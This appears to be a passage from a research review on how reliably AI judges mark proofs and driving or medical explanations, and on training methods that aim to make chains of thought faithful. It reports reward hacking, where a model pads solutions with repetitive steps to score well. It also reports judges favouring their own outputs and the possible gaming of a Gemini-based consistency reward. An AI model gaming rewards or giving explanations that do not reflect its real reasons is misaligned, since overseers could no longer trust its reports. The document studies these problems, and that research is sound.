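Real judges show the same conflict. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark model-written proofs from two 2025 olympiads, using a single prompt and no reference solution. Its marks correlated fairly well with human marks (0.66), but only 32% were within one point of them. Giving every proof the most common mark would have raised that to 56%. The judge could recognise a complete proof, but it almost never gave a mark below 3, so proofs that made little or no progress got too much credit.

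RefGrader adds a workflow that builds a marking scheme to suit the approach a proof takes:

1. Group the known solutions to the problem by similarity.
2. Find the group closest to the proof.
3. Break a solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide the seven points among them.
5. Look for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the known solution, and award the points.

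One version gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of. These are the results on the same olympiad proofs:

| Method | Correlation | Average error | Within one point | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.66 | 2.32 | 32% | 0.36 |
| Plus a similar known solution | 0.71 | 2.27 | 29% | 0.42 |
| Plus a marking scheme | 0.73 | 1.49 | 63% | 0.67 |
| Plus extra points for harder ideas | 0.79 | 1.33 | 67% | 0.72 |

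The marking scheme reduced the average error by a third but barely changed the correlation, so reporting only the correlation would have hidden most of the benefit. On a second set of problems, averaging repeated runs of the single prompt did not consistently help, which suggests that the workflow's benefit doesn't come only from extra computation.

The right measure depends on how the judge is used. To pick the best of several proofs, a judge only has to rank them well. When ProofGrader chose among 16 proofs of each problem, human experts gave its choices 4.14 points on average, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have earned. The choices of a judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. But a benchmark that reports how good a model's proofs are needs accurate marks, so a judge that always gave two points too many would be useless for that.

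### ProofGrader's mistakes

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. These errors nearly cancel in an average over many proofs, but they still matter to someone who needs to know whether a particular proof is sound.

Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs on which ProofGrader and the experts disagreed widely. Some of the proofs that ProofGrader marked too generously followed the layout of the marking scheme closely but rested on a false claim. It gave too little credit to a solution by DeepSeek-R1 that began with wrong equations, started again and reached a valid argument. The experts marked the final argument, while ProofGrader also took off points for the false start. Raw chains of thought are full of false starts, so a judge that takes off points for these would probably mark the chains too harshly.

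ProofGrader did worst on proofs by o3, the model it is built on. It was off by more than one point on 28.9% of o3's proofs, 23.3% of Gemini's and 16.9% of the remaining ones, which must be DeepSeek-R1's (the paper prints Gemini's name twice). Ma and colleagues also tried Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 as judges, and each made its largest errors on its own proofs. Both made smaller errors on o3's proofs than on Gemini's, so ProofGrader's result can't be due only to o3's proofs being harder to mark.

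Favouritism alone doesn't explain the judges' errors either. Gemini scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, but o3 scored its own 0.37 too low. DeepSeek-R1 scored its own proofs 0.99 too high and Gemini's 0.96 too high, so its scores seem to have been too high in general.

Self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own output, is one of several known biases in model judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also lists position bias, in which the order of two responses affects which one the judge prefers, and a preference for wordy responses. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that can also process images were influenced even more by wordiness than by order. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones, so no single correction for length would suit every judge.

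Self-preference is particularly hard to establish. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may rate its own text higher because the text really is better. Expert marks help by showing whether the judge's mark was too high.

### Credit for work that isn't there

Most tests of model judges use text written by models. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 224 answers that high-school students wrote to 14 problems in mathematics exams. For comparison, language models wrote another 224 answers to the same problems in the style of students. Human experts marked both sets.

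| Marker | Exact mark (students) | Off by two or more (students) | Exact mark (models) | Off by two or more (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |
| Second human (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% | – | – |

The second human's results show that the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently. In one published case, a student had to find angle B of a triangle, choose two conditions that fix the triangle, and calculate its area. The student correctly found that B is 60° and chose conditions that gave b = 3 and a + c = 6. The student then wrote that a = b = c = 3 by the law of cosines, and calculated the correct area, 9√3/4.

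The answer leaves out the algebra that leads from the conditions to the three sides:

b² = a² + c² − ac = (a + c)² − 3ac

9 = 36 − 3ac, so ac = 9

Two numbers with a sum of 6 and a product of 9 must both be 3. The student also didn't explain why the remaining condition was unsuitable or why only one triangle is possible. The expert gave 9 out of 14 marks, and Gemini 3 Pro gave all 14. Gemini's reasoning was that, although the algebra was missing, mentioning the law of cosines "implies this step was performed".

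It may have been, but three equal sides are also an obvious guess for a triangle with a 60° angle, and a reader can't tell from the text which happened. A judge that fills such gaps would be poor at finding cases where a model asserts a conclusion without doing the work, which are the shortcuts that Arcuschin and colleagues looked for in competition mathematics.

Mao and colleagues examined 64 cases in which Gemini was off by at least two marks. They attributed 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation, 20 to gaps in logic that the expert penalised more heavily, and 26 to disagreement about how serious an error was. In one such disagreement, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x, which equals sin 2x, with 2 sin 2x. Gemini pointed out the error but still gave 11 marks out of 14, while the expert gave 2.

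Asking Gemini to verify the work before marking it raised the share of its marks that were off by two or more from 28.7% to 34.8%. Some of the gap between students and models may come from the data. Software transcribed the students' handwriting and the researchers had the material translated into English, while the model-written answers needed no transcription. Mao and colleagues removed badly transcribed answers, but smaller errors could remain.

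In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested more directly whether judges notice missing work. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step and deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of each. Three judges still rated the solutions' completeness at around 3 out of 4. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, one of the three judges, which also saw the deleted steps when setting them. The exact size of the error is therefore uncertain, but a score near 3 is plainly too high for most of these solutions.

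Mittal and Arike also planted one illogical step in each solution. Given the whole solution, the judges reported an error in 88–94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40–55% of the originals. GPT-4.1 flagged about 89% of the altered solutions and 55% of the originals, so if half of all solutions contained an error, only about 62% of its flags would be right. The judges identified the planted step in 56–68% of the altered solutions. Mittal and Arike call the properties being judged faithfulness, but they are coherence, validity and completeness, which are aspects of quality.

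### Judging answers about driving

Many questions about driving lack the reference solution that an olympiad proof has. One example is what would have happened if the car had accelerated instead of slowing down. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such questions in its benchmark, IEDD-VQA, which tests models on bird's-eye videos reconstructed from recorded traffic. A language model, GLM-4.7, scores each answer from 0 to 10 for its causal reasoning and awareness of safety.

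To check the judge, three researchers in automated driving and traffic safety independently scored 100 answers. They didn't know which model had written each answer or what score GLM-4.7 had given it.

| Compared with | Correlation | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.21 |
| Researcher 2 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Researcher 3 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
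| Average | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.22 |

The correlations are good evidence that the judge can usually tell better answers from worse ones, but it is less clear whether 1.22 points is a small error. GLM-4.7 gave several of the tested models average scores between 0.36 and 2.52. If most of the 100 answers scored that low, a judge that gave them all the same low mark might have had a similar error. Feng and colleagues don't report how the scores were spread or whether the judge was too generous or too strict. They also don't report how well the three researchers agreed, so there is no human standard to compare the judge with.

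Judges do much better when they only have to extract a fact from the text. In *VLADriveBench*, a panel of three models labelled what action a driving model's text stated, whether it mentioned the obstacle, what colour it gave for the traffic light, and whether it contained anything invented. On 200 samples, agreement between the panel and people (kappa) was above 0.94 for all four labels. The panel also received the true type and position of the obstacle, so the task needed little judgement.

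Even a yes-or-no label can be hard to assign. Young's classifiers had to decide whether a chain acknowledged a planted hint. On hints about a stolen answer key, two of them agreed in 82.3% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.35. People and models can both find the word "pedestrian" in a sentence. Deciding whether a sentence presents something as a reason is harder, and deciding how many points to deduct for a gap in an argument is harder still.

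### What no reader can judge from the text

Better rubrics and stronger models may close much of the gap between judges and experts, especially since most of the judges tested here date from 2025. Judges would then grade quality better, but they still could not measure faithfulness. If one driving model brakes because of a pedestrian and another because of the dashboard's brake indicator, but both write that they are slowing for the pedestrian, neither a judge nor an expert has any basis for giving them different marks.

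A judge given the camera images and the planned path could check whether the pedestrian is there and whether the car slows down, but not why it slows down. A judge that compared text with driving would have favoured ORION over the Alpamayo models, although the meaning of ORION's text had no recognisable effect on its path.

Judges can still help test faithfulness if an experiment supplies the causal evidence. For instance, researchers could erase pedestrians from the images, run the model again, and have a judge label which of the thousands of new texts still mention a pedestrian. Judges agree with people almost perfectly on narrow tasks like this.

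## Can training make explanations more faithful?

Developers can also use a judge's scores as a training reward. Alpamayo-R1's training rewarded chains that matched a reference explanation and the planned path, and DEFT-RLVR rewarded chains that met a judge's criteria. Both improved the qualities they rewarded. Most of the researchers who train models to reason better have not edited the chains to test whether such training also makes them more faithful.

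### Better driving without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, first asked whether reinforcement learning improves a driving model's reasoning as well as its driving. They ran two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 recorded scenes. For each scene, an annotator compared the two chains of thought with the camera image and judged whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had planned a path closer to the human driver's.

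The later version improved the car's sideways position most reliably when its chain of thought was also better. But its paths were often better even when the chain had not changed or the annotator preferred the earlier version's chain. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right. The 200 scenes fall into six categories, so some groups are small, and a better path with the same chain doesn't show that the path is independent of the chain. The comparison does suggest that rewarding accurate paths doesn't reliably improve the chain.

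### Five checks from scene to path

The researchers therefore trained a planner of their own, which writes in fixed stages. It describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names a decision on speed and steering (such as "yield" and "lane keeping"), and gives 24 positions for the next six seconds. Five checks compare these stages:

1. The scene description fits the camera image.
2. The scene supports the justification.
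3. The decision follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the decision.
5. The path also does what the justification says.

A chain counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. By the researchers' strict standard, each stage of a faithful chain depends only on the one before it, so a mismatch anywhere means the chain is not faithful.

Passing all five checks is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful, as they acknowledge. A model could brake because of the dashboard's brake indicator just as a pedestrian steps out, and pass every check even though its text had no influence on the path.

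Even the claim that a chain must pass the checks to be faithful depends on their definition of faithfulness. The model that brakes for a signpost it misclassified as a pedestrian fails the first check, but its chain is faithful in the sense that Barez and colleagues now use. The first two checks mainly measure quality, and the other three measure agreement between the model's written chain and its plan.

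### How Pinocchio turns the checks into a reward

Using a large model to run five checks on every attempt during training would be slow, so Foutter and colleagues trained a smaller one, called Pinocchio. They collected 40,000 records, drawn equally from four sources: chains that Google's Gemini wrote for recorded drives, the planner's own early outputs, records with one part swapped for the same part of another record, and records into which Gemini inserted a contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each record on the five checks, and Pinocchio was trained to predict the labels.

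Four people also labelled 100 of the chains. Gemini's labels matched their majority label in 87–95% of cases, depending on the check (kappa 0.52–0.83). Pinocchio matched Gemini's labels on new records with an average accuracy of 87%, and its lowest accuracy was 78%, on the second check.

That check also differs from how it is described. Gemini was told to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description, so a justification can pass even if it cites a pedestrian who is not in the description. Some of the inserted contradictions would also have passed, because Gemini had rewritten only the description and the justification still fitted the image.

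During reinforcement learning, the planner makes 16 attempts at each scene, and each attempt earns this reward:

reward = −(path error in metres) + (sum of log P over the five checks) + format score

P is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that a check passes. The format score is 1 for well-formed output and −10 otherwise. If P is 0.95 for all five checks, the sum is about −0.26. If P drops to 0.05 for one check, the sum is −3.20. A single clear contradiction is therefore penalised as much as 2.9 metres of extra path error.

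### Results on German roads

The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with other rewards, starting from the same model each time. One came from a model judge that used Alpamayo-R1's prompt to grade chains against a reference. Another, the swapped-text reward, was higher when the planner was more confident in its path with its own text than with text for a different manoeuvre.

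| Reward | Path error | All five checks passed | Description fits image | Path fits decision | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Swapped text | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Model judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio with path accuracy | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

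Training with Pinocchio gave a path error 0.16 metres, or about 4%, higher than training with the reward for path accuracy alone. Pinocchio's lead over the model judge comes from the two path checks. The planner trained with Pinocchio described the scene less accurately than the one trained with the judge, but its driving matched its text more often. The lead was smaller on American scenes, at 64.8% against 62.4%.

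Rewarding path accuracy alone accounted for almost half of the total gain in consistency. Most of that improvement was in the match between the path and the text, while the descriptions of the scene barely improved.

### One model family in every role

Gemini wrote the example chains, labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the results in the table. The planner may therefore have partly learned to write text that Gemini scores highly. The human check doesn't rule this out, because those 100 chains came from Pinocchio's training data, not the final planner. After four rounds of training on Pinocchio's scores, the planner may write text that Gemini overrates in new ways.

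The planner could have raised its score by writing vaguer justifications. Under Gemini's instructions, a justification passes the fifth check if it makes no specific claim about the car's movement, so "proceeds with care" would pass where "slows to a stop" might not. The paper doesn't report whether the justifications became vaguer. Gemini had also seen the car's actual path when it wrote the example chains, and was told to justify the manoeuvre without mentioning that path. Huang and colleagues found that seeing the path leads models to invent reasons.

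The researchers never replaced the finished planner's text to see whether the path would change to match. This test would have been especially interesting on the model trained with the swapped-text reward, because that reward comes closest to their strict standard. That model was no more consistent than one trained with a reward for path accuracy, but consistency can't show whether the path depends on the text.

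### Five scenes against three

The study did include one experiment that changed the input. Gemini painted a hazard, such as a fire, a falling cyclist or a vehicle driving the wrong way, into 66 German scenes. It then compared each model's output before and after the edit. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Model | Text identifies the hazard and a fitting reaction | Path reacts appropriately | Text and path react consistently |
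|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Trained with the model judge | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Trained for path accuracy | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The paper's main result is a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5 in the last column, but this is five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The difference in how often the path reacted (21 against 10) is more substantial, but the path of the planner trained only for path accuracy also reacted more often than Alpamayo's.

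As with blurred images, a painted hazard can affect the text and the path separately, and that appears to have happened here. Pinocchio's planner reacted appropriately in 21 scenes, but its text clearly identified the hazard in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path responded to something that the text left out or described badly. By the researchers' standard, information had reached the path without going through the text.

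### Reasons taken from a rule-based planner

Developers can train a model on text that gives the real reasons for a path, instead of rewarding better text. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, get this text from three rule-based planners that drive a simulated car. One keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead, another adds rules for changing lanes, and the third proposes several paths, rejects the unsafe ones and picks the best of the rest. Software records the values a planner used and turns them into sentences about the scene, the rule in force, the options and the decision. Gao and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write this text before producing the path.

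| Text before the path | Path error over 3 s, three cameras | Paths with large errors | Path error over 3 s, eight cameras | Paths with large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Concise | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

This is a much larger benefit than in the DriveMind study, where written reasoning didn't improve planning at all, probably because the text here nearly contains the path. In one example, a car approaches a red light, and the text gives its distance from the light at half-second steps as 11.6, 9.4, 7.3 and 5.4 metres. These distances imply that the car has moved 2.2, 4.3 and 6.2 metres from its starting point, and the first three positions in the path are 2.17, 4.27 and 6.18 metres ahead.

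A model that has already written those distances has little left to calculate, so its path may well depend on them. But Gao and colleagues measured only path error, and only in simulation. An experimenter could test this dependence by changing "9.4" to "15" in the text and seeing whether the car plans to stop later. Gao and colleagues call the reasoning faithful by construction, which is true of the rule-based planner but not necessarily of a model that imitates it, as with DriveLM's simulator data. They also list more consistent explanations among their contributions, but report no measurement of consistency.

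### Choosing which solutions to learn from

In mathematics, *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined a reward for right answers with step scores from a process reward model. Simply adding the two led the model to pad its solutions with repetitive steps that scored well. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% with the answer reward alone.

Their alternative, PROF, uses the step scores only to decide which solutions to train on:

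1. The model writes several solutions to a problem.
2. Software separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones.
3. It ranks the right ones by their average step score and discards the lowest.
4. It keeps a similar number of wrong ones, chosen at random or for their low step scores.
5. The model trains on what is left, with a reward for the answer alone.

The best version raised accuracy to 51.7%. The filter itself is fairly weak. Before training, Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of right answers, and discarding the lower-scoring half removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%. Among the solutions that remained, the share with flaws was

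26.3% × (1 − 0.659) / 0.5 ≈ 17.9%

Claude found flaws in 6% of right answers after training with PROF and in 8% after training with the ordinary reward. The two audits used different solutions, but they suggest that most of the improvement came with the ordinary reward.

The paper calls this more faithful reasoning, but Claude was looking for errors, which is a matter of quality. The rubric rewards for miracle steps also targeted quality. The researchers also restarted the models from individual steps and found that PROF's steps led to the right answer more often. This shows the steps were useful places to continue from, but not that the original answer depended on them. The researchers didn't test that by editing steps.

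### Rewarding the route to a diagnosis

*MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a medical model for reproducing a reference line of evidence. To build the reference, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write reasoning for about 10,000 difficult cases and kept only the reasoning that reached the right answer. Three other models broke this reasoning into links, such as "biopsy confirms invasive ductal carcinoma", and the researchers kept each link that at least two of these models found. Software then worked backwards from the diagnosis to find the links that led to it, and removed any direct link from A to C if A also led to B and B to C.

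The result is the critical evidence graph, and the model's chain earns marks for matching it:

reasoning score = 0.5 × concepts covered + 0.3 × links reproduced + 0.2 × links in the longest connected part

total reward = 0.6 × right answer + 0.3 × reasoning score + 0.1 × correct format

The diagnosis still counts for more than the evidence. A response with a perfect line of evidence but a wrong diagnosis scores 0.4, while one with the right diagnosis and no matching evidence scores 0.7.

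Llama-3.1-8B answered 41.0% of questions correctly on average across three benchmarks. This rose to 53.2% after it was trained to imitate chains of thought written from the graphs, and to 56.9% after reinforcement learning. These averages are calculated from the individual scores; the paper gives 55.6% and 58.6% for the two trained versions. So roughly three-quarters of the gain came before the new reward was used.

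A panel of three model judges gave the final model's reasoning 8.64 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for the best competitor. The judges graded only chains that ended in a correct answer. Human experts graded 500 of the chains, and the panel's scores were within half a point of the experts' in 73.6% of cases.

"Evidence faithfulness", one of the panel's five criteria, measures grounding, as an example in the paper shows. A competing model, AlphaMed-8B, diagnosed a rare skin reaction to water before mentioning the biopsy. An expert gave it full marks for evidence faithfulness because every finding it cited was in the case, but no marks for logical coherence because it had assumed its conclusion. Mu and colleagues didn't remove findings or edit chains to see whether the diagnosis would change, so their reward, like the clinical rubrics, can't rule out a diagnosis recalled from memory.

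### Training on the steps that change the answer

The most direct approach is to measure how much each step affects the answer and train on that. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, a method they first called FRIT, replace one step of a chain with an irrelevant fact from the same field, written in the same style. The model continues from there, and the step's score is

score = log(probability of the original answer with the original chain) − log(probability of that answer with the altered chain)

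A score of 1 means that the original answer has become about 2.7 times less likely. The researchers keep altered chains that score between 0.5 and 8, because lower scores usually mean that the model ignored or corrected the false step, and higher scores usually mean that it wrote nonsense. They then train the model on the text that followed the false step, giving more weight to chains with higher scores.

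They tested the result by intervention, on three models and three sets of questions. These are the average scores, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K), before → after | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 (50% → 41%) | 0.07 → 0.72 (77% → 84%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 (90% → 87%) | 0.09 → 0.45 (87% → 91%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 (90% → 90%) | 0.03 → 0.58 (87% → 86%) |

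The "before" results come from a comparison model that the researchers had trained on answers alone, which may have weakened its reliance on the chain and made the gain look larger. The largest relative gains, up to 18-fold, start from a baseline near zero. For Qwen3-4B, replacing a reasoning step on a yes-or-no question now makes the original answer about 1.8 times less likely, whereas before it made hardly any difference.

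The scores also rose in all nine combinations when Swaroop and colleagues truncated chains instead of replacing steps. LIFT doesn't train on truncated chains, so this is better evidence that the models had come to rely on their text.

Such reliance can lower accuracy. The training leaves out cases in which the model corrected a false step, so it favours continuations that carry an error forward. This may be why Mistral's accuracy in arithmetic fell by nine points. The paper describes the changes in accuracy as not significant, but the margins of error for this one don't overlap. The method also appends the right answer to some of the disrupted chains. This seems to work against the method's purpose, because it teaches the model to answer correctly after reasoning that doesn't lead to that answer.

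LIFT makes the steps matter, but nothing in it rewards a chain for naming every cause, such as a planted hint.

### Closing the direct route

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) trained a small model to make its answer depend more on its chain. However, the question can still affect the answer directly, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats as the defining feature of an unfaithful chain. *CASE* (2026) combines training with a mask that blocks this direct route when the model answers, so that the question can affect the answer only through the chain. On four sets of questions, measured faithfulness was on average more than 37% higher than with the strongest alternatives, and accuracy was competitive.

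But the model still has access to the question while it writes the chain, so the text that the mask lets it use for the answer could itself be a rationalisation.

The same mask would be hard to use in a car, because words don't describe space precisely enough for the part of the model that plans the path to work without camera images.
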